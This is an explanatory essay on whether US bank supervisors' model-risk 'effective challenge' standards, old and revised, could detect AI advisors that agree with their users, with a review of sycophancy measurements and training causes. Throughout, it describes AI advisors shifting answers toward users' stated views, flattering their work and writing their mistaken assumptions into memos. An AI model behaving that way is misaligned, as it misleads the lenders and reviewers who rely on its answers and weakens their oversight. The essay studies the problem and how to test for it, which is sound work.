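# Can bank supervisors' effective challenge standards catch AI advisors that agree with their users?

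## What bank model-risk standards ask for and what effective challenge means

In US bank supervision, effective challenge means critical analysis of a model by objective experts who have the competence, independence and standing to get the model changed. Supervisors first had in mind statistical models that estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default next year or how much a bond portfolio could lose in a bad week. Banks now also give their staff AI advisors, which run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Staff consult them for analysis, drafting or judgement.

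AI advisors tend to shift their answers toward what the user believes or wants, without evidence that justifies the shift. Researchers call this sycophancy. A lender who asks whether a borrower's sales forecast is reasonable, and adds that she thinks it is, may get a more favorable answer than a colleague who asks without giving an opinion. Whether effective challenge could find and correct this fault depends on how bank supervisors work and what they expect of banks.

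### Supervisors, guidance and law

A bank supervisor is a public agency that inspects banks to check that they operate safely and obey the law. Three federal agencies do most of this work in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks, including most of the largest. The Federal Reserve oversees the holding companies that own banks, and some state-chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and oversees most of the remaining state-chartered banks. The agencies' inspectors, called examiners, read a bank's internal files and question its staff. If they find a weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that the bank's management must address. Serious cases can lead to an enforcement action, such as a public order or a fine.

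The agencies issue both binding regulations and non-binding guidance, which describes practices that supervisors regard as sound. The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), itself a regulation, states that examiners do not criticise a bank for "violating" guidance, though they may cite guidance for examples of safe conduct when they criticise a bank on other grounds. A group of petitioners had asked the agencies to confine formal criticisms to breaches of law and demonstrably unsafe practices. The agencies declined, arguing that examiners do the most good when they catch a bad practice before it becomes a breach. Two public interest groups worried that the rule already went too far, and one of them argued that it would signal to banks that they had wider discretion to ignore guidance.

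Two pieces of guidance matter for effective challenge. The first is the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that withdrew it. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter text, attached to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

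Guidance has influenced banks more than its legal status suggests. Schroeder (2026) noted in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically comply closely with such documents. The law firm Orrick observed in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the 2011 guidance led to heavy spending on validation cycles, documentation and reporting structures. The industry complained that examiners applied the guidance more rigidly than its text required.

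That force is now weaker. In the 2026 guidance the agencies state that they will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it, though under a footnote they may still act when poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. Then in August 2026 the OCC and FDIC moved some way toward what the petitioners had asked for. Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that they told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, and Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reported that examiners were also told to give less attention to process and documentation. Effective challenge is a process, and a bank can go without it for years before a loss appears, so examiners now have less licence to insist on it.

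### Models, model risk and AI advisors

The 2011 guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to data and produces quantitative estimates. A model has input, processing and reporting components. A default model, for instance, takes in a borrower's income, debts and payment history, combines them by a formula, and reports a probability of default in a form a loan officer can use. The 2026 definition is narrower. The agencies added the word "complex", dropped "mathematical", and left out simple spreadsheet arithmetic, software that follows fixed rules not based on theory, and generative AI.

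Model risk is the potential for harm when people base decisions on model output that is wrong or that they misuse. The Federal Reserve and OCC traced it to two causes. The model may contain an error, anywhere from its design to its computer code, or the bank may misuse a sound model, as when a lender applies a model of loan defaults built on salaried employees to the self-employed. Sycophancy fits neither description well. The wrong answer is an error, but it appears only because of how the user asked, and people normally consult an advisor with an opinion already in mind. Because developers are responsible for errors and business units for misuse, each group can reasonably blame the other.

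How much checking a model deserves depends on its materiality, which the agencies now define by the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on its output. A bank may do little more than list and monitor a model it judges immaterial. The agencies also ask banks to consider risk in aggregate, because a shared assumption or data source can cause errors in many models at once. A single AI advisor can also create aggregate risk, because a tendency to agree with users would affect thousands of answers a day, even though any one answer may matter very little.

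Bank staff ask AI advisors to write first drafts of credit memos (the documents that make the case for a loan), answer questions about risk, and review analyses before they go to a committee. Lucy (2026), in *OpenAI launches financial tool for Wall Street bankers*, described a product that connects OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model to company data from firms such as PitchBook, and that may threaten the role of junior analysts. The largest US banks are increasing their use of digital assistants, according to PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026). In *US Bank, CoBank, Rocket share AI use cases at AWS event*, Crosman (2026) found the examples that the three lenders presented in May more practical than transformational.

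Supervisors tend to see drafting as one of the lower-risk uses of AI. In November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners who look at banks' use of AI. The title is the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence. The framework suggests that a crude program with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only gives "internal drafting assistance". That ranking makes sense if the danger lies in what a system can do by itself, but a sycophantic advisor affects decisions through the person who reads and signs its draft.

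### Validation, the model inventory and internal audit

Validation is the work of checking whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. It has three components, and they are the same in the 2011 and 2026 texts:

- **Conceptual soundness:** reviewers examine the model's design, its assumptions and the evidence from its development.
- **Outcomes analysis:** reviewers compare the model's outputs with what actually happened.
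- **Ongoing monitoring:** the bank repeats its checks while the model is in use, to see that it still performs as expected.

Validation normally comes before a model's first use. Under the 2011 guidance, banks that found significant deficiencies in a model were to keep it out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed. They were also to review every model at least once a year. The 2026 text leaves the timing to the bank and drops much of the instruction on method. Orrick pointed out that the dropped passages include those on benchmarking and on the analysis of overrides, which are cases where staff ignore or reverse a model's output.

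The model inventory is the bank's list of its models. In 2011 the agencies wanted it to show each model's purpose, its actual or expected use, any restrictions on that use, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned validation. In 2026 they described an inventory as common industry practice and asked that it hold enough information for the bank to understand its model risks. The inventory determines what validators look at, so a tool missing from it will probably not be validated.

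Internal auditors evaluate whether the bank manages model risk rigorously and follows its own policies, rather than validating models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC asked them to assess validators' objectivity, competence and standing, and whether validators had the right incentives to report problems. Auditors who had done some of the validation could not take part in the overall assessment. The 2026 text keeps the general role but omits the list of tasks. Xiao (2026), in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, reported risk managers' warnings that US authorities are using auditors in place of supervisors and that this could compromise the auditors' independence. If the risk managers are right, the agencies are relying more on internal audit while giving it less written guidance.

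### The two definitions of effective challenge

The 2011 guidance makes effective challenge a guiding principle and defines it as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and "produce appropriate changes". The 2026 guidance defines it as "critical analysis conducted by objective experts" who evaluate a model's risk and "effect appropriate changes" at every stage from development to monitoring. Correct analysis that changes nothing does not meet either definition.

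Each text then names three conditions that the challengers have to meet.

| What the challenger needs | 2011 wording | 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | "Competence": technical knowledge and modelling skills | "appropriate expertise to conduct a critical and objective challenge" |
| Freedom from bias | "Incentives": separation from the developers, well-designed pay, a supportive culture | "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" |
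| Power | "Influence": explicit authority, stature, and backing from senior management | "organizational standing and influence to effect any change" |

The conditions on knowledge and power are much the same in both, but in the middle row the agencies changed at least their emphasis. In 2011 they addressed what would motivate someone to find fault with a model, partly by saying that banks could tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews and to how critical and unbiased those reviews were. In 2026 they ask only for enough independence to keep the challenger objective. They mention incentives elsewhere in the document, in a parenthesis, as an example of a conflict of interest between model developers and validators. Independence removes a reason to keep quiet about a fault, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to look for one, as testers must do to find sycophancy.

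The 2026 guidance adds a sentence saying that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review" and not on how the bank organises its risk management. In principle, this is a smaller change than the notable shift away from independence that Orrick saw in it. The Federal Reserve and OCC had already written in 2011 that independence is "not an end in itself" and "should be judged by actions and outcomes". They also listed the evidence to consider: how full and clear the documentation is, what problems objective parties have identified, and what management did about them. The 2026 text keeps the principle but omits this list, so a bank whose validators report to the wrong person can now quote the guidance in its defence, and examiners have no list to check its claim against.

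The 2026 text also leaves out a warning that bears directly on AI advisors, though this omission has drawn less attention. Both texts encourage questions from the people who use a model, but in 2011 the agencies warned that such questions are "asymmetric", because users seldom challenge a result that works to their advantage and may even conclude that a model is safe because its results look favourable. The 2026 text says that managers may raise questions "particularly when the outcomes are unexpected". A sycophantic advisor's output is both favourable and expected, since it matches what the user already thought. User feedback, the easiest source of challenge for a bank to get, is therefore least likely to catch this fault, so the bank needs somebody who does not share the user's view to look for it.

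### Second opinions, audits and devil's advocates

Several familiar practices resemble effective challenge, and a bank can easily count one of them as the real thing.

A second opinion gives the bank a comparison, but its author needs no authority and nobody has to act on it. Benchmarking is in effect a second opinion from another model. The Federal Reserve and OCC treated a close match between models as evidence in the first model's favour, but they also warned banks against "a false degree of comfort". Two AI advisors that both lean toward the user can create that false comfort, because they will agree closely with each other whether or not the user is right.

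Internal auditors check whether challenge took place. They can confirm that the validators had authority, met their deadlines and closed their findings, but still not know whether the model works. The OCC's examiner framework puts audit and challenge under a single heading, "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge", which may encourage banks to treat one as a substitute for the other.

Devil's advocacy is the practice of assigning someone to argue against a proposal, whatever that person believes. It can help a committee that has agreed too quickly to reconsider, but the members know the advocate is not objective and can discount the objections. A challenger in the supervisors' sense is free to conclude that the model is sound. The difference is sharper when the advocate is an AI advisor. If a lender tells the advisor to attack her memo, its objections show that it follows instructions, but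 not that it would have raised a serious problem with the loan if she had asked for help getting it approved.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a bank's head of commercial lending owns an AI advisor that the division's lenders use every day, and somebody has to challenge it.

The first candidate is a specialist in language models who works for the head of lending. Her knowledge is excellent, but the advisor's owner sets her bonus. The 2011 guidance lets developers and users do some of the validation themselves, as long as an independent party critically reviews that work and carries out further checks. She could therefore run tests, but someone outside the division would have to review them and do more. Under the 2026 guidance, her reporting line does not decide the matter. Her independence must be "sufficient", a word the agencies do not explain. The older guidance still offers the best way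 to decide, which is to look at her record. If she has reported faults that lost the division time or business, and the division then fixed them, that is better evidence of her independence than an organisation chart. If she has never reported such a fault, the only evidence is the chart, which counts against her because it places her under the head of lending.

A reviewer from another department who has no stake in lending but also no relevant skill fails under both texts. The 2011 version is more exacting, since it calls for technical expertise as well as familiarity with the line of business and the model's intended use. Few people have both kinds of knowledge for an AI advisor. A veteran credit officer can tell a weak loan from a strong one but may not know that the wording of a question can change the advisor's answer, while an engineer who knows this may not notice that the answer is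 bad credit analysis. A bank can hire outsiders to fill the gap, but the Federal Reserve and OCC expected it to keep a designated insider who could understand and evaluate their results, so it still needs some expertise of its own. An unskilled reviewer also does harm, because he will find little to object to in an AI advisor's fluent writing, and the bank will file his clean report as evidence that independent challenge occurred.

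The last candidate is able and independent, but nobody acts on her findings. She shows that the advisor rates the same borrower more favourably when the lender mentions wanting to do the deal, and the division thanks her but changes nothing. Her analysis is excellent, but there has been no effective challenge under either definition. The 2011 test of influence is a pattern of actual cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or how it used one. Changes in use matter a great deal here because a bank that rents its AI advisor from a technology company generally cannot retrain it. The bank can still forbid certain uses, rewrite the advisor's standing instructions, or tell lenders to ask their questions without first giving their own view, and any of these would count. However, the test cannot distinguish a reviewer who is ignored from one who has examined only sound models, because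 neither has any changes to point to.

### Challenge of the advisor and challenge among people

People can challenge an AI advisor, but the advisor can also change how well people challenge one another. These two issues are easy to confuse because both involve an AI that agrees with its users and a bad decision that nobody stopped.

For example, a lender might draft a loan memo with the advisor's help and tell it that she believes in the borrower. A credit officer, whose job is to question the memo, then asks the same advisor whether the cash-flow forecast holds up, and remarks that it looks fine to him. If the advisor agrees with both of them, the credit committee sees a proposal that has satisfied two people, although neither met any resistance. The officer's questioning of the lender has failed. Supervisors reserve the term "effective challenge" for models, but banks also depend on this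 kind of questioning, and the 2011 guidance encouraged a culture of "questioning and challenging of decisions".

The two problems can occur separately. A bank might test its advisor thoroughly, reduce sycophancy to a low level, and still find that staff now ask the advisor questions they used to ask a sceptical colleague. Another bank might never test its advisor and suffer little harm, because its credit committee reads the accounts for itself and argues. A bank can deal with a faulty advisor through better testing and tighter limits on use. If the problem is weak challenge among people, it needs rules about who must form a view before consulting the advisor, or without consulting it at all.

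If validators themselves use an AI advisor to plan their tests or write up their findings, its tendency to agree with them can weaken the review that is supposed to expose that tendency.

### The argument in five premises

The case for relying on effective challenge to catch a sycophantic AI advisor depends on five premises, all of which must hold because strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. If each had an 80% chance of holding at a given bank, independently of the others, the chance that all five held would be about one in three. The 80% figure is only illustrative, and the premises are probably not independent. A bank that is careful about one is likely to be careful about the rest, which would improve the odds.

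1. **A standard reaches the advisor.** Some supervisory expectation has to cover a tool that answers in prose. The agencies excluded generative AI from the 2026 guidance, so support for this premise has to come from elsewhere. If it fails, a bank can still challenge its advisor, but only because it chooses to.
2. **Sycophancy is a measurable fault.** A tester must be able to tell a shift toward the user's wishes from a justified update, in which the user supplied new evidence and the advisor was right to change its answer.
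3. **Validation tests would bring it out.** A fault that a laboratory can measure may still escape the tests that banks actually run, especially if the testers never tell the advisor what they hope to hear.
4. **The challengers are independent of it.** They need distance from the advisor's owner, as the guidance has always implied, and also from the advisor, which nobody had to consider when models produced only numbers.
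5. **A finding leads to change.** Somebody with authority has to alter the advisor, restrict its use or withdraw it, even when the people who use it every day are happy with the answers they get.

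## What counts as sycophancy in an advisor

A single answer rarely shows whether an AI advisor is sycophantic. Suppose a loan officer asks whether a borrower still meets a covenant (a promise in the loan contract, such as keeping debt below four times annual earnings) and adds, "this covenant looks fine to me". The advisor agrees. It may have read the accounts correctly, or it may have followed the officer's remark. To find out whether the remark changed the answer, a tester has to ask the question again without it.

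### Comparing two answers

The neutral prompt contains the question and the documents. The user-view prompt adds a statement of what the user thinks or prefers. If that statement carries no evidence, it should leave the answer alone, so any loss of accuracy measures the fault:

**Sycophancy = P(correct | neutral prompt) − P(correct | user-view prompt)**

P(correct | neutral prompt) is the share of right answers the advisor gives when a tester asks the neutral version many times. If the advisor is right 90 times in 100 on the neutral prompt and 70 times in 100 after the officer states a mistaken view, the difference is 0.20. The tester needs many tries because a language model can answer the same prompt differently across runs, so a single change from right to wrong may be due to chance.

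Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran an early version of this comparison. They asked five AI assistants general-knowledge questions, first plainly and then with the user suggesting an answer and adding "but I'm really not sure". A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 27%. Those assistants are long out of date, but most later researchers kept the design.

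The formula can mislead when the user happens to be right. Agreement then raises accuracy, say from 90 to 98 in 100, for a score of −0.08. A tester who averaged this with the 0.20 above would report 0.06 and conclude that the advisor was nearly harmless. Sharma and colleagues' summary measure averages over right and wrong suggestions, so their separate figures for each are more informative. A bank whose officers are usually right faces the same problem. An advisor that simply echoed an officer who is right 95% of the time would also be right 95% of the time, but the bank would learn nothing from its agreement.

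### How far an opinion should move an answer

An experienced officer's opinion is often informative, and the answer to many banking questions is a probability that nobody can mark right or wrong at the time. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, handles both problems. It multiplies the old odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

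Suppose the advisor, when asked neutrally, puts the chance that the borrower will breach the covenant next year at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3. Suppose also that officers say "looks fine" about 80% of the loans that go on to comply and 60% of those that go on to breach. When an officer says this, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a breach by 60/80, which gives odds of 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. If the advisor answers 15% after hearing the remark, the fall from 40% to 33% is justified and the further fall from 33% to 15% is sycophancy.

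Few banks keep records of how often their officers' remarks prove right. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measured sycophancy without needing such records. They asked models for a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion from a named third party, and with the same opinion from the user. An opinion given without reasons should count equally whoever holds it, so they treated the extra movement toward the user as sycophancy. They measured movement in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), in which a shift of 0.40 takes a probability from 50% to about 60%. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini moved 0.40 when the opinion was the user's, but it also moved 0.32 when the opinion was a third party's. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, moved 1.16, and almost all of that depended on the opinion being the user's.

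Subtracting the shift that a third party's opinion would also cause may understate a model's sycophancy, since a stranger's unsupported opinion may deserve no weight. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic by adding claims in favour of wrong answers to exam questions. The models also followed unsupported claims from neutral third parties, though less often than the user's. They most often followed claims from sources that looked reliable. The whole unjustified shift toward the officer's view harms the bank, including any part that a colleague's opinion would also have produced.

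Their results also show why a low sycophancy score can be a bad sign. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a credible source made the same suggestions, Opus adopted 27% and Sonnet 98%. Half of those suggestions would have corrected a mistake, so Opus must have rejected some valid corrections. An advisor that never changes its answer would score zero for sycophancy, but it would be little use to an officer who has just received new audited accounts.

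### Faults that look similar

An advisor that always miscalculates the debt ratio is wrong on both prompts, so the difference between them is zero. This is error rather than sycophancy, and an advisor can make many such errors and still get a perfect sycophancy score.

Language models also invent facts, such as a waiver that the lender never granted. If the waiver appears under both prompts, the officer's opinion did not cause it. If it appears only after the officer says the covenant looks fine, the invention is also sycophantic. A reviewer who logs only the invention will then look for the cause in the document search and miss the officer's remark.

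An advisor can legitimately tailor its answer when the user's goals change the right answer. A retiree and a thirty-year-old should get different portfolio recommendations, but the expected loss on a given bond is the same for both. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026), a study of financial tasks, counts as sycophancy the mistakes that a system makes only because it has information about the user. The study also recorded whether the system acknowledged that the user's preferences had affected its answer. Such an acknowledgement lets the reader discount the answer, but it does not correct a wrong loss estimate.

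Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a fault of the human. People can over-rely on an advisor even if it never flatters them, and a sceptical user can catch sycophancy when it occurs.

### A private fact and a one-sided request

A trader asks an AI advisor how much a portfolio could lose in a bad month. The advisor answers $4 million, of which one bond accounts for $3 million. The trader then mentions that the desk has signed a contract to sell that bond on Friday, "so the risk is basically nothing". The contract is real and the advisor had no way of knowing about it, so lowering the estimate to $1 million is justified, even though it pleases the trader. If the advisor calls the risk negligible, it has gone further than the contract justifies. To measure the excess, a tester needs to compare that answer with the advisor's answer to a neutral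 prompt that includes the contract but leaves out the trader's conclusion. If she compares it with the answer to the original question, she will count the whole fall as sycophancy, including the justified $3 million.

Suppose the buyer fails to pay and the portfolio loses the full $4 million. The update was still justified. Shapira and colleagues argue for judging an update by the support available when the model made it, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer. Validators who compare outputs with outcomes could easily mark this update as a failure.

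The advisor usually cannot check that the contract exists. In the same experiments, most models changed their answers nearly as much when a user merely reported a lookup tool's result as when the tool itself returned it. A dishonest trader could therefore get the lower estimate by making up a sale. The advisor's mistake would be credulity more than sycophancy, and the best protection is for it to state that its figure depends on the contract, so that somebody else can ask to see it.

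A senior executive who asks only for the case in favour of an acquisition poses a different problem, because the advisor is supposed to follow instructions. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives a cue, the answer shifts toward it, and the shift costs accuracy, independent reasoning or a correction that was due. They suggest testing the third by asking whether "a knowledgeable, honest, objective advisor" would have said something materially different. The executive's request meets the first two conditions, but whether it meets the third depends on who will use the document. An honest advisor could write a one-sided brief for a committee that will also hear the case against. If the executive were about to decide alone, the same advisor would also mention a problem such as the target's main licence expiring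 next year.

Current models often fail to make this distinction. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measured how far a model's expressed support for a claim follows the user's apparent attitude to it. A score of 20 means the model's answers move about a fifth as far as the user's stance does. They tested both questions and instructions, keeping only instructions where the user clearly needed the truth. All 18 models scored higher on instructions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about zero on questions and 19 on instructions, where the leading models ranged from 17 to 70. A request to draft a credit memo is an instruction, so an advisor that corrects a lender in conversation may still write her mistaken assumption into the memo.

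### Facts, flattery and framing

The covenant example concerns a fact, but researchers also use the word "sycophancy" for flattery and for accepting a bad framing. An advisor flatters when it calls a weak memo rigorous because the lender says she wrote it. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to comment on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, and found that the comments were warmer if the user claimed to like the text or to have written it. Accepting a bad framing is harder to notice. A lender might ask how to structure an extension that will get a borrower through "a temporary dip" in sales. The advisor can propose a sensible structure and say nothing false, yet never mention that the decline may be permanent.

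Myra Cheng and colleagues built the ELEPHANT benchmark to measure what they call social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's self-image. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark and describes how it works. Models answer thousands of requests for advice, and another model records whether each answer validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's premise. Human answers to the same requests provide a baseline. A further test uses 1,591 disputes from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with each dispute told once from each side. A model that clears both tellers is sycophantic, because the verdict should not depend on who tells the story. This test applies the logic of the two prompts to questions that have no answer key. The advice scores rely on comparison with human answers instead,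 so a model that is warm toward everybody can do badly on them without shifting toward any particular view.

A good result on one kind of sycophancy is weak evidence about the others. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Similarly, when Shapira and colleagues disabled 1,000 of the billions of weights in two small models, the models gave way on facts much less often, but the change had no consistent effect on flattery or social sycophancy.

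Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 covered open capitulation on facts, while only 11 covered the failure to correct a user's flawed premise or factual error. Of the 106 experts they also surveyed, 94% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts differed widely over which behaviours qualify. If a bank tells its validators to test for "sycophancy" without defining it, they will probably test for factual capitulation because most available benchmarks measure that, even though credit memos are more exposed to framing.

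Users may not report the other kinds of sycophancy either. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a rating scale for conversations with no right answer. The scale separates excitement from obsequiousness, and people tended to view the excited responses positively.

### How training produces agreement

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, it learns from example questions with good answers. In preference training, people pick the better of two answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the language model until its answers earn high rewards.

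The usual explanation of sycophancy starts with the people who rate a model's answers. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to see which features of an answer made raters more likely to prefer it. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

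*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how a small bias can grow under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common form of preference training. In the paper's idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and the extra reward for agreeing gives those answers a multiplier 1.5 times that of corrections. Training then raises agreement to 39%. Doubling β squares the 1.5 and raises agreement to 49%. Even with the doubled β, a model that started at 1% would reach only about 2%, because there is little agreement to amplify. Sycophancy should therefore grow most on questions where the model was unsure before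 training, as it often will be about credit judgements.

Publicly available reward models scored agreeing answers higher than correcting ones on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts that contained a user's mistake. Selecting high-reward answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

This account fits OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025, and 89% of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed named preference training as the primary cause. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 make this account look too simple. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers then at Meta, examined three collections of human ratings and counted how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one and how often it was less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's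 collection, 8.6 in a second and only 1.5 in a third, and it was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

Yang and colleagues tested three small open models at every stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. But some of the fine-tuning material came from larger models that had gone through preference training, so raters' preferences may have influenced the small models before their own preference training. The three models are also far smaller than any model a bank is likely to use.

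On this evidence, preference training can amplify sycophancy but is probably not its only source, so a supplier's promise of better raters would not be enough to rule it out. The bank itself controls one contributing cause. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A bank that has its advisor remember each lender's history and preferences may be making the advisor more sycophantic.

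### The economics of yes men

The economist Canice Prendergast described a similar process among people in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). A manager who wants the truth asks an analyst to investigate a question. He cannot observe how hard she works, so he compares her report with his own rough impression and pays her more when the two are close. This method is reasonable because a careful analyst's findings should usually be close to the impression of a manager looking at the same facts, but it also rewards her for guessing what he thinks.

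Suppose a subordinate's evidence points to a 4% loss on a portfolio, while her manager believes the loss will be 1%. If she knows his figure and her bonus depends only on matching it, she reports 1% and the bank learns nothing from her evidence. More often she has only a hint that his figure is 1%. If she predicts his figure by giving two-thirds of the weight to the hint and one-third to her own evidence, she reports (2/3 × 1%) + (1/3 × 4%) = 2%. A naive manager who trusts her work as much as his own averages 1% and 2% and expects a loss of 1.5%, whereas an honest report would have brought him to 2.5%. He is also too confident, because he sees two nearly equal estimates and thinks they are independent. The manager in Prendergast's model expects some shading, but he cannot fully correct for it because he does not know what she guessed about his view. The firm can get more honest reports by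 weakening the link between pay and agreement, but she will then put in less effort.

In preference training, a rater who cannot independently check an answer is in a similar position to the manager. He will tend to prefer the answer that matches what he already believes, even if he dislikes flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* includes a related conjecture that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers.

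The comparison with an analyst fails once training is over. The analyst slants her report because she expects a bonus, and she would stop if somebody else judged her work on its accuracy. Shapira and colleagues tested a similar change with language models. They told the models that only accuracy counted, and that either the user or an independent grader would see the answer. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. A bank can rewrite an analyst's bonus plan, but by the time it rents an AI advisor, the training rewards have already shaped how the model behaves. Standing instructions that warn against sycophancy reduced it in these experiments, but they also made the models less responsive to reliable sources.

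The analyst also has one manager to please, whereas an AI advisor tends to agree with whoever is asking. A lender who likes a loan and a credit officer who doubts it may each get the advisor's support on the same afternoon. The bank could find that contradiction, but a human yes man who consistently sides with the boss wouldn't produce one.

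## Whether US standards reach an AI advisor

No federal guidance in force in December 2026 specifically calls for banks to subject AI advisors to effective challenge. The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces new text, images or code, from the guidance that uses the term. Examiners can still ask about an advisor on other grounds, including the OCC's examiner framework, the guidance on suppliers and the general duty to run a bank safely, but these mostly leave the bank to decide what a good answer would be.

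### What the April 2026 guidance covers

Under the definition that the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC adopted, a model must be complex, rest on statistical, economic or financial theory, and turn data into "quantitative estimates". An AI advisor is complex, and it works by statistics, since it picks each word using probabilities computed from the preceding text. But a paragraph on why a borrower's margins fell is not a quantitative estimate. A bank's validators could argue that the probabilities behind each word are estimates, but nobody at the bank sees or uses them, and the same argument would make a phone's predictive keyboard a model. Much of what an AI advisor writes would therefore probably fall outside the guidance even without an explicit exclusion. If the advisor also puts the chance of a covenant breach at 15%, that statement looks much more like a model's output than the rest of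 the answer does.

The agencies also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, and generally exclude smaller ones unless they use many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. Most banks are far smaller. Greenfield (2022) testified to Congress for the OCC that it supervised 1,109 banks, the vast majority with less than $1 billion in assets. Before April, the OCC had already relaxed its expectations of small banks by confirming that they need not validate their models every year (FindKnowDo, *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*).

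A size limit makes more sense for models that banks build themselves, since small banks build few, than for a rented AI advisor. A $2 billion bank can subscribe to the same product as a $2 trillion bank and get the same tendency to agree with users, but it has far fewer people who could test for it.

For banks above the threshold, the guidance has little legal force, since the agencies have promised not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They kept the right to act on unsafe practices "stemming from insufficient management of model risk", but read literally, those words don't cover an AI advisor, which isn't a model under the guidance. That gap matters little, because the agencies' power to act against unsafe practices comes from statute and covers anything a bank does. Under the 2011 guidance, an examiner could have started by asking for the validation report. But to use the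 statutory power, she has to show that lenders relied on the advisor, that it leaned toward their views, and that the resulting loans put the bank at risk.

The agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) from the guidance in a footnote, describing them as "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own "risk management and governance practices should guide" its choice of controls for any tool the document does not cover. The standard an AI advisor must meet therefore depends on how demanding the bank's own AI policy is. An examiner could probably criticise a bank more easily for having no policy than for having one that never mentions sycophancy.

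The OCC's guidelines for large banks set minimum standards for how those banks govern risk. The OCC's *1557-0321 Heightened Standards NPR Supporting Statement Filed with OMB* explains that a covered bank should "establish and adhere to" a formal, written framework. If that framework requires independent review of AI tools, an examiner can hold the bank to it, but if it doesn't, the guidelines do not supply a test of the advisor's answers.

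The footnote is also inconsistent with the rest of the guidance, in which the agencies match the amount of checking to a model's materiality. The footnote's exclusion depends only on the technology. The guidance therefore covers a statistical model that helps a large bank price a small portfolio of boat loans, but not an AI advisor that hundreds of the bank's commercial lenders consult every day.

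### The position before April 2026

The 2011 guidance also did not settle whether US standards reach an AI advisor. Its definition of a model allowed inputs that were qualitative, such as a lender's description of a borrower, or based on expert judgement, but the output had to be quantitative.

The OCC addressed this limit in a 2021 booklet on model risk management for its examiners. The booklet acknowledged that AI output is not always quantitative, and asked for risk management in proportion to the function the AI supported, whether or not the bank classified it as a model. That would have covered an AI advisor that drafts credit memos. Google, which sells AI services to banks, treated the 2011 guidance and the booklet as the existing guidance for AI. In a white paper, it asked regulators to clarify that using AI does not by itself put a model in a high-risk tier. This would lighten the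 treatment of AI under the guidance but still leave it covered.

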